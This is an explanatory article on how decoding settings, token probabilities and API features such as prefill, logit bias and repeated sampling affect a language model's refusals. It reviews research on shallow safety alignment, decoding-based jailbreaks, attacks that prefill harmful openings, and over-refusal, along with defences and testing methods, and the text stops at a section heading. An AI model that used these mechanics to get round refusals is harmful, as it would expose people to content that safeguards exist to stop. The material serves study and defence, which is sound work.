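# How sampling settings, token probabilities and API features affect a language model's refusals

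## How a model turns scores into text and what an API lets users change

A large language model is a program that continues text. The companies that build chat models train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud, and a reply that declines is called a refusal. Software developers mostly reach these models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the provider's servers and receive the model's answers. Many APIs also accept settings that control how the servers pick the words of an answer. Developers use these settings to get varied drafts for a writing tool, repeatable output for a test suite, or a fixed format that a program can parse. The settings also matter for refusals, because the model produces a refusal word by word like any other text, and the probability of a refusal is usually a little below 100%.

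### Scores, probabilities and the choice of a token

Models work with tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, go through a single step of the process. The model takes in all the text so far, meaning the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever part of the answer already exists. From this it computes one raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative, and they don't add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

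$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. A piece of software called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of logits for the next position. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write token by token:

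$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

with $x$ for the text that came before and $y_1$ to $y_n$ for the tokens of the passage.

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities, $e^{(z_i-z_j)/T}$, depends only on the gap between their logits and the temperature. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the ratio and halving it squares the ratio, so a high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it, without changing the tokens' ranking. Raising the temperature increases the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest factor. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps and logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The most likely step, looking up the order, has a probability of 86.9% at temperature 0.5, 63.7% at 1 and 45.3% at 2. The least likely, denying the request, has a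 probability of 0.1%, 1.9% and 7.9% at the same temperatures.

The decoder can use these probabilities in two ways. A sampling decoder divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as one token's probability, then generates a pseudo-random number and picks the token whose segment contains it. A greedy decoder always picks the most likely token. Users normally request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to 0, but the formula can't use that value because it divides by the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the software usually treats 0 as a special case and switches to greedy or nearly greedy decoding.

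Top-k and top-p cut the distribution before the draw. Top-k keeps the $k$ likeliest tokens. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced under the name nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ whose probabilities sum to at least $p$. Both rules set every other token to zero and rescale what remains:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in V} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \in V$$

where $V$ is the set of tokens kept. Holtzman and colleagues were trying to fix bad prose. Text that they sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, drifted into nonsense, and they blamed a tail of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up fairly often. They objected to top-k because one fixed $k$ suits few situations. Where hundreds of continuations are reasonable, a small $k$ throws good ones away, and where one token has nearly all the probability,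 a large $k$ lets in tokens that don't belong.

When a model begins a refusal, one token tends to have most of the probability. If that token has a probability of 98%, top-p at 0.95 keeps only that token, whereas top-k at 50 also keeps 49 unlikely alternatives, some of which may begin an answer.

### A toy refusal

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a request with one of only two tokens. One starts a refusal and has a logit of 4, and the other starts an answer and has a logit of 0. At temperature $T$, the probability of the answering token is $1/(1+e^{4/T})$.

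| Setting | Refusing token | Answering token |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| Temperature 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Temperature 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 100% | 0 |
| Temperature 2, top-p 0.95 | 88.1% | 11.9% |

The answering token comes up about once in 56 draws at temperature 1, once in about 3,000 at temperature 0.5, and about once in eight at temperature 2. The model's weights and logits are the same in every row.

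The last two rows show that temperature and top-p interact. At temperature 1, the refusing token alone has more than 95% of the probability, so top-p 0.95 removes the answering token. At temperature 2, the refusing token has only 88.1%, so top-p also keeps the answering token to reach its threshold, and the model can choose it. The switch happens at a temperature of about 1.36. This assumes that the software applies temperature before truncating, which is how Hydari and Iqbal define the rules. If it truncated first, the answering token would have zero probability even at temperature 2. A top-p value is therefore of little use to a tester without the temperature and the order of operations.

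One published measurement suggests that a gap of 4 is close to realistic. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a Python toolkit for building and testing dialogue agents, reports first-token probabilities for Llama-3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. On harmful requests, the token "I", as in "I cannot", had an average probability of 0.95. On harmless requests, no opening dominated, and the most likely one averaged 0.26. The average of 0.95 leaves 5% for all other openings on harmful requests, some of which will also begin refusals.

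### From one token to a whole refusal

In practice, whether a reply is a refusal depends on more than one token. A reply that starts with "I" can continue as "I can help with that", and a model can start answering and then refuse a sentence later.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably the first token indicates a refusal. They took questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, removed the multiple-choice options, and sampled 10 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7. Of the 3,713 refusals, 99.5% began with "I", compared with 1.7% of the 32,967 other answers. Because non-refusals were so much more numerous, about 13% of all answers that began with "I" were not refusals. For Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model that refused far less often, the same calculation gives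 about 40%, with two opening tokens counted as signs of refusal. These figures may somewhat overstate the first token's reliability, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and could have counted refusals worded differently as non-refusals.

One way to get past the first token is to add up the probabilities of whole refusing phrases. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, defines the probability of refusal for a request $x$ as

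$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S} P(y \mid x)$$

where $S$ is a list of refusing phrases and each $P(y \mid x)$ is a product over the tokens of the phrase, as in the formula for a passage above. This needs no sampling at all, only access to the model's probabilities. Its weakness is the list, since a refusal in words that nobody thought to include adds nothing to the sum.

For safety the more useful quantity is usually the probability of harm. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define query risk for a request $c$ as

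$$Q(c) = P_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\,[\,h(x;c) = 1\,]$$

Query risk is the probability that a judge $h$ (a classifier or another model that labels answers) labels an answer $x$ sampled from the model as harmful. It is not one minus the probability of refusal, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce something harmless if the answer is vague, wrong or incoherent. Query risk also depends on the sampling settings and the judge, so a value means little unless both are reported. It can be very small without being zero, and Angell and colleagues found that for some requests a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 samples or more.

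In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took the prompts that seven open-weight models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten new answers to each. At temperature 2, 91.9% of the sampled answers were still coherent refusals, averaged over the models and three benchmarks. The toy model's 88.1% is close to this, partly by luck.

The toy example is misleading about repeated draws. If every request had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal, ten independent draws would produce at least one loss for about 57% of requests. Howard and colleagues found a coherent non-refusal among the ten answers for only 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model. Some of the difference is probably garbled text, which counts as a lost refusal but not as a coherent answer. The rest suggests that some requests lose their refusal often and others hardly ever, a variation that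 a single logit gap can't represent.

Reasoning models add another layer. These models write a chain of thought, a stretch of working text, before the answer proper, and the answer's probabilities depend on what that text happens to contain. With $r$ standing for a possible chain of thought, the probability of a refusal is an average over all of them:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid x, r)$$

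*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports prompts for which different chains of thought led to different outcomes, but regenerating the final answer from a completed chain hardly changed the result. To find the sentences responsible, the researchers cut these chains after each sentence and had the model finish ten times from each cut. The researchers chose these prompts because they showed this pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is. It does show that the outcome can be almost fixed long before the first token of the visible answer.

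### What the controls do

An API control can affect a refusal in five ways, and the names of the parameters don't always make clear which one is involved.

| What the control does | Examples | In the toy example at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reshapes the distribution | Temperature, top-k, top-p, logit bias, schemas (constrained decoding) | The 1.8% becomes another number, possibly zero |
| Reveals the distribution | Returned log-probabilities | The user reads −4.02 for the answering token and can work out the 1.8% |
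| Draws from it again | Several completions per request, seeds, retries | Each draw still has a 1.8% chance, and ten independent draws have about a 17% chance of at least one answering token |
| Fixes the start | Prefill | The first draw never happens |
| Sets how much the model reasons | Effort levels, thinking on or off | The logits themselves change |

Temperature, top-k and top-p reshape the distribution according to tokens' rank and probability, regardless of what the tokens mean. They affect a refusal only because its opening token happens to rank first. Users can target specific tokens with logit bias, which makes chosen tokens more or less likely, and with schemas, which restrict which tokens are possible.

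Log-probabilities can reduce the number of requests needed to measure a token's probability, and returning them does not change the output. Suppose a user wants to know whether the answering token has a probability of 1.8% or 0.03%. One request can be enough if the API returns the value for that token. Otherwise, the user has to sample many times and count. This helps testers as much as anyone else.

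Drawing again is the hardest of the five for a provider to take away. Even without a parameter that returns several completions at once, users can send the same request twice. Seeds belong in this group because a seed sets the starting point of the pseudo-random numbers. The same seed should reproduce a draw and a new seed gives a new one, but neither changes the probabilities.

Prefill lets the user write the opening of the answer, and the model generates the rest using probabilities conditional on that opening. The product formula then omits the factors for the tokens the user supplied.

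The reasoning controls are the newest and the least like the others. Anthropic's migration guide for its Claude Opus 5 model lists five effort levels, from low to max, and describes thinking as on by default. The model rejects prefill and any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. The guide presents effort as a setting for cost and speed, but changing it also changes how much text the model writes before it answers, and therefore the context in which it computes the answer's logits. Whether this makes refusals more or less likely can't be derived from the softmax and has to be measured.

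### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

Deployed services often return different answers to the same request even under greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers and so should give the same answer every time. Anthropic's guide tells developers who relied on temperature 0 in earlier models that this setting "never guaranteed identical outputs".

Computers round numbers to a limited count of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. Horace He, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), gives an extreme example: on a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Logits are computed from very long sums, so adding the terms in a different order can give slightly different logits.

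Thinking Machines Lab argues that the usual explanation for why the order differs between two runs of the same request misses the main cause. That explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working in parallel, which finish in an unpredictable order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give it in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, in a passage that Thinking Machines Lab quotes. But the same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on one GPU with the same data, gives exactly the same bits each time, and computing a language model's logits typically involves no step whose result depends on which core finishes first.

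A server saves time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the other requests in the batch vary. The low-level GPU routines, called kernels, split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes, because a split that is fast for a large batch wastes capacity on a small one. This affects three operations in the model: matrix multiplication, attention (the step that combines information from different positions in the text) and a normalization step. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of simultaneous requests would give the same results. But users don't control how busy the server is, so to them the output varies for no visible reason.

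Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, by requesting 1,000 completions, each 1,000 tokens long, of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about where Feynman was born, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the lab rewrote the kernels so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical throughout.

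Changing that one property removed all of the variation, which is fairly strong evidence for the batch explanation. But the result comes from one prompt and one model, so the count of 80 may not be typical.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the variation can change a test score. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With the 32-bit format FP32, the standard deviation was zero. Models without a long chain of thought varied by 2 points or less on the same benchmark. The experiment deliberately changed the batch size and hardware, so its results fit the Thinking Machines Lab account as well as the paper's own.

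The two studies tested facts and mathematics rather than refusals, but an example from Yuan and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much rounding could affect a refusal. In two runs that had been identical up to that point, the two leading tokens had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in the first run, then 46.64% and 46.65% in the second, which reversed their order. The gap between their logits changed by about an eighth of a logit. The gap of 4 in the toy example is some thirty times larger, so a refusal with that margin should survive any batch. Rounding is more likely to matter when a refusing and an answering token are nearly tied. Reasoning models may be more vulnerable, since a near-tie anywhere in a long chain of thought can change the text before the answer begins.

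Software can make a model's outputs identical across repeated runs, but generation is slower. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with a smaller model. The standard software finished 1,000 short completions in 26 seconds, while the deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the same kernels, for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

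Even then, the guarantee holds only for a fixed set-up. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may produce different values. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) shows that greedy outputs can diverge when the number format changes. It proposes a correction that reduces the divergence and adds under 4% latency at small batch sizes, but does not guarantee identical text. Replaying a temperature-0 refusal test exactly would require keeping the kernels, hardware and number format constant, and customers of a hosted API generally control none of these.

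## Why a trained refusal can depend on the sampling settings

Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, some of it harmful. They then train the base model to be an assistant that refuses some requests, which researchers call alignment. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Both methods adjust the model's probabilities, and neither is designed to delete what the base model learned about continuing harmful text.

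The softmax gives every token with a finite logit a positive probability, so training can make a harmful opening rarer but can't reduce its probability to zero. Training also has less effect as the refusal becomes more likely. SFT minimizes $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the next token in the example refusal, and each step changes that token's logit in proportion to $1-p$. This factor is 0.5 when the refusing token has a probability of 50%, but only 0.018 at the toy model's 98.2%, so more training on the same example changes little. If the decoder samples a token from the remaining 1.8%, whether the model still refuses depends on the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

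### Alignment a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that training often barely changes the base model's probabilities for later tokens in an answer. They call alignment shallow when it changes the distribution mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to start a refusal.

To test this, they needed to see what aligned and base models predict in the middle of a harmful answer. They took the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and generated a harmful answer to each with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then fed these answers to the base and aligned versions of two small open models, Llama 2 7B from Meta and Gemma 7B from Google, and compared the two versions' predictions for each next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at position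 $k$ is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary, $x$ is the request, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. The divergence is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

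Such a small change can be enough because even a base model will continue a refusal once one has begun. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI requests. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The aligned versions produce such words on their own. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of cases, and the aligned Gemma began with a single phrase in 96.7%.

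The product formula for a passage shows why this matters for sampling. For a harmful answer $h$ with tokens $h_1$ to $h_n$,

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_2,\dots,h_n \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make the product small by lowering only the first factor. Suppose the first factor is 1.8% and a harmful continuation is then nearly certain. The chance of a harmful answer is about 1.8%, and a setting that raises the first factor to 11.9% raises that chance to about 11.9%. If training had also lowered the chance of a harmful continuation to 5%, the same setting would raise the chance of a harmful answer from 0.09% to only 0.6%, ignoring the setting's effect on later tokens.

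Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example answers for SFT have no reason to write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In RLHF, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal produces almost no harmful openings for training to penalize.

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues found that changing only the decoding settings could make open chat models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Howard and colleagues later set out to solve this problem. Qi and colleagues attribute it to shallow alignment. In their account, when random sampling picks an opening that isn't a refusal, the training does little to stop the model from going on to answer the request.

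### Training a model to return to a refusal

If the weakness comes from missing training examples, developers can write them. Qi and colleagues built examples from a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that breaks the answer off. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 sets of this kind, mixed with harmless requests, to minimize

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

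where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $x'$ is a harmless request and $y'$ is the original model's answer to it. The second term keeps the model's ordinary behavior in place. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2. They set $k$ to 0 half of the time, which gives a plain refusal, and otherwise drew it at random between 1 and 100.

| Test of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
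| Answer already contains 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already contains 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-optimized text added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Machine-optimized text added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied decoding settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are two other sets of harmful requests, and Huang and colleagues had used MaliciousInstruct in 2023. The decoding tests varied temperature, top-k and top-p. In the paper's tests without any attack, the original model gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of HEx-PHI requests, so varying the settings accounts for nearly all of the 54.9%. The recovery training reduced that rate to about one request in nine.

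The measured loss of capability was small. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 points. None of these benchmarks is built to detect whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

Recovery examples also give a model extra practice at refusing, which might have produced the improvement without any added depth. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that controls for this. Using the same safety data, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on plain pairs of requests and refusals, and another on recovery examples with 50 harmful tokens. When an answer already contained 25 harmful tokens, the first copy went on to a harmful answer in 75.3% of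 cases and the second in 3.8%, so practice at refusing doesn't explain much of the gain. The protection weakened as the harmful text got longer. At 100 harmful tokens, twice the number in its training examples, the second copy went on to a harmful answer in 20.9% of cases.

Qi and colleagues' other remedy protects refusals when a customer fine-tunes a model for a new task. It penalizes moving away from the original model's probabilities, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on a set of summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, but with the penalty the rate was 3.2%. The penalty lowered the quality score for summaries from 51.7 to 50.1 and accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%, although Gemma lost no accuracy on the mathematics task. The result supports the claim about early tokens, since keeping the probabilities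 of the first five close to the original model's preserved most refusals. The remedy leaves later tokens as weakly protected as before.

Howard and colleagues alter the decoder and leave the model unchanged. Their software starts each answer with greedy decoding. If the opening matches a list of known refusal openings, the software returns the greedy refusal. Otherwise it discards the opening and samples at the temperature the user requested. At temperature 2, this raised the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%, averaged over seven models, and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for other requests.

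This method increases over-refusal because it also preserves the model's mistaken refusals. On the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, a benchmark that pairs harmful and harmless requests, all seven models' answer rates were 1.2 to 8.1 percentage points lower than under direct sampling. The method also cannot stop a model from answering a harmful request that it already answers under greedy decoding.

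A developer who checks for over-refusal with an old test suite may miss it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini, refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a widely used suite, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in the newer FalseReject.

### Why training changes later tokens less

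Lyu and colleagues attribute shallowness to autoregressive consistency, their term for a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken. After the first few words of a refusal, the base model already gives the rest a high probability. The push of $1-p$ on these later tokens is therefore small from the start of training, and almost all of the training signal falls on the opening. They prove a version of this for SFT and for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. If the base model gives each later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the contribution of later positions to the training gradient shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

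Lyu and colleagues' proof needs next-token probabilities close to 1. In their measurements, the probability rose sharply after the first positions, but to values of around 0.5, which they argue are already high for open-ended text. At 0.5 their bound is too loose to restrict anything, so the theorem describes an idealized case and the measurements support only its general direction.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also blame weak gradients at later positions, but explain them differently. They argue that early tokens influence every later prediction and that the signal for late tokens has to pass through a longer context. On Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model than those Qi and colleagues compared, they found the same decline in KL divergence, from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later.

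They tested the idea by subtracting a penalty from the logit of every token that the base model favored more than the aligned model did. When the answer had started harmfully, this penalty reduced the share of harmful answers from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores also fell from 68.0 to 66.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 53.3 to 48.6 on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. Running two models for every token takes a lot of compute, so they moved the penalty into training and report 48% to 98% fewer successful attacks on Llama and Qwen models.

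The tokens that the base model favored were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so although the penalty clearly works, it may do so by pushing the model away from the base model in general, without restoring anything specific to safety. Qi and colleagues note a similar limit in their own measurements, since KL divergence measures the size of a difference but not whether it makes answers safer.

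Measuring suppression directly on unsafe text avoids this ambiguity. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, suppression between token positions 20 and 100 averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a staged training method. The models trained with the staged method were also more resistant when an answer had begun harmfully.

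Depth from the start of the answer is only part of the problem. Lyu and colleagues found that recovery training transferred poorly to harmful text that appeared partway through a refusal, and that training on such interruptions protected the model much better.

### Whether a different opening leads to a harmful answer

When Qwen2.5-7B's sampled answer to a harmful request doesn't open with a stock refusal, the model usually still refuses in other words. The strongest reading of the shallow account, that a model gives a harmful answer whenever sampling misses the stock refusal, is therefore mostly wrong for this model. Howard and colleagues sorted its sampled answers to harmful requests that it refused under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, 52.7% of the answers lacked a stock refusal opening. Of those, about 86% were still refusals, about 12% were coherent non-refusals, and the rest were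 mostly garbled. At temperature 1, far more answers kept the stock opening, and 84% of those that lost it were still refusals.

These results conflict with the Llama 2 experiments less than they seem to. Qi and colleagues tested answers that already contained harmful content. A randomly drawn opening is usually milder, such as a remark about the law or a statement of what the assistant is for, and can easily continue as a refusal. Sampling risk therefore depends on the probability of drawing an opening that begins to comply, which is smaller than the probability of drawing one without the stock refusal phrase.

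Stock phrases are also less typical of refusals than they were. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the reasons models give for refusing, found that GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models mostly refused without giving a reason, and often from a template. Most of the newer models gave ethical reasons, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 92% of its refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* compared a search for refusal openings with the verdicts of two judges. The search found refusals in 7.0% of Claude Opus 5's answers and the judges found them in 11.5%, because the model often opens a refusal conversationally. For GPT-5 mini, the search found more refusals than the judges did (32.8% against 20.9%), because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers.

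It is a separate question whether the alignment of these newer models is shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense. Outsiders can't repeat the token-by-token comparison without the base models' probabilities.

### What happens inside the model

Signs of a refusal appear in a model's internal activations before it generates the first token. Howard and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 on all seven models. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, the word "sorry" became the leading prediction only in the 22nd or 23rd of 28 layers. Epifantsev and colleagues also found that refusals of open-ended questions in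 biology, chemistry and cybersecurity build up gradually over the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

These findings don't rule out harmful answers under sampling, because the classifier predicts the greedy answer and not every sample. Temperature and top-p act on the logits after the last layer, so the sampler can draw an unlikely token even when the model's internal state clearly indicates a refusal.

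*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as an answer gets longer, the model's activations make it easier to tell whether the answer is harmful. The signal is clear only when the researchers insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and it is weak at the tokens of the answer itself. Shallow alignment may therefore be partly a failure to use information the model already has.

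### Reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model can consider a request before its visible answer begins, but one early draw can still determine whether it refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* suggests that this depends on how the model was trained. In an 8-billion-parameter model that learned its reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain of thought often determined whether the model refused. For one request, two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 15 completions each. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome formed gradually over the chain of thought.

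OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about written safety policies, while the imitating model has no documented safety-specific training. That may explain the contrast, but the two models also differ in size and design, and the researchers chose requests for which the outcome varied.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training a model to write an assessment of the request, commit to a decision, and then reply. The difference between the trained model and its untrained counterpart is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades during the reply. When the researchers overwrote the decision, they could make the reply safer or less safe. The decision is still a sampled token, so its probability matters much as the first token's does in an ordinary chat model, but the model computes that probability after writing the assessment.

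### Refusals that come late

A model sometimes starts to help and then declines, so a compliant opening does not always lead to full compliance. Shallow alignment alone does not explain this reversal.

Such refusals were rare in the one count available. Howard and colleagues examined 8,512 greedy refusals from seven open models and found 31 that opened as compliance and declined later. In 29 of these, the refusal came before any of the requested content, typically right after an offer to help, so most look like refusals with a polite introduction. All but one came from two small Gemma 4 models and Llama-3.1-8B, and one Gemma template recurred. The model had begun to supply what the user wanted in only two cases. The count probably misses some cases, because the researchers stopped every answer at 128 tokens and examined only refusals that their method had failed to catch.

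A model may refuse partway through an answer because the evidence of harm accumulates until it outweighs the tendency to continue. *Any-Depth Alignment* suggests this explanation because it reports a signal that strengthens, but no experiment here tests it directly. On a hosted service, a provider's classifier can also halt an answer during generation, so a late stop may not come from the model.

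## Testing refusals across temperatures and seeds

Safety benchmarks often send each harmful request to a model once and record whether the model refused. Above temperature 0, the response is a single random sample, so a second run may give a different result. To find out how often that happens, a tester has to send the same requests repeatedly under several settings and compare the answers.

Models refuse blatantly harmful requests nearly every time, so a test set made up only of them makes any model look consistent. Most of the variation comes from borderline requests. Harmless requests belong in the set too, because otherwise a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

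A reasonable minimum is to test at temperature 0, the service's default temperature and one value in between. Top-p and top-k should stay the same throughout, since truncation can cancel the effect of a temperature change, as it did in the toy example. Each temperature needs several seeds, or plain repeats if the API has no seed parameter. The tester then has to confirm that the service applied each setting, because some services don't.

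Next, a judge labels every answer, using a separate label for incoherent text. The tester keeps the raw answers so that a second judge can label them too. For each temperature, the tester should report the share of answers with each label and the share of requests whose label changed between seeds. Twenty answers to one request provide little information about other requests, so the tester should compute error bars by resampling requests, not individual answers.

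### Larsen's study of four small models

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) ran this kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The 876 requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar public set, and contained no added attack text. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), with top-p and top-k off, giving 20 answers per request per model and 70,080 in total. A judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial (limited information with warnings) or compliance.

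Larsen summarizes the labels for a request $p$ in a Safety Stability Index (SSI):

$$\mathrm{SSI}(p) = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of answers with label $c$, and $N$ is the total number of answers, normally 20. The SSI is the share of answers with the most common label. One request for a copyrighted passage got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 compliant ones, so its SSI is 10/20, or 0.5. Larsen calls a request unstable if its SSI is below 0.8. Depending on the model, 6.7% to 12.0% of requests were unstable.

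The index measures consistency, not safety. Another copyright request got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones. Its SSI is 0.55, slightly higher than the first request's, although the model complied more than twice as often. A request that the model answered harmfully all 20 times would score a perfect 1.

Larsen also reports a flip rate, which is the share of requests that got at least two different labels.

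| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Flip rates rose with temperature in three of the four models, and in Qwen 3 8B they leveled off after 0.3. The average effect across all requests was clear but small because most requests never changed label. The mean SSI within a single temperature fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. The flips at temperature 0 come partly from rounding effects that make greedy decoding vary between runs, and partly from the judge.

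A flip doesn't always involve a harmful answer, because a change from a refusal to a partial answer also counts. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. So for about one request in nine, the models complied fully in some answers but not in others. When Larsen counted partial answers as compliance instead, the average flip rate was 17.8%.

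Flip rates also depend on how many answers the tester collects. Suppose a request gets an unusual label 5% of the time. The chance of seeing a flip is about 23% with five answers and about 64% with 20. This is one reason the last column is higher than the others, and it means flip rates from studies with different numbers of seeds aren't comparable.

### Why compliance was lowest at temperature 1

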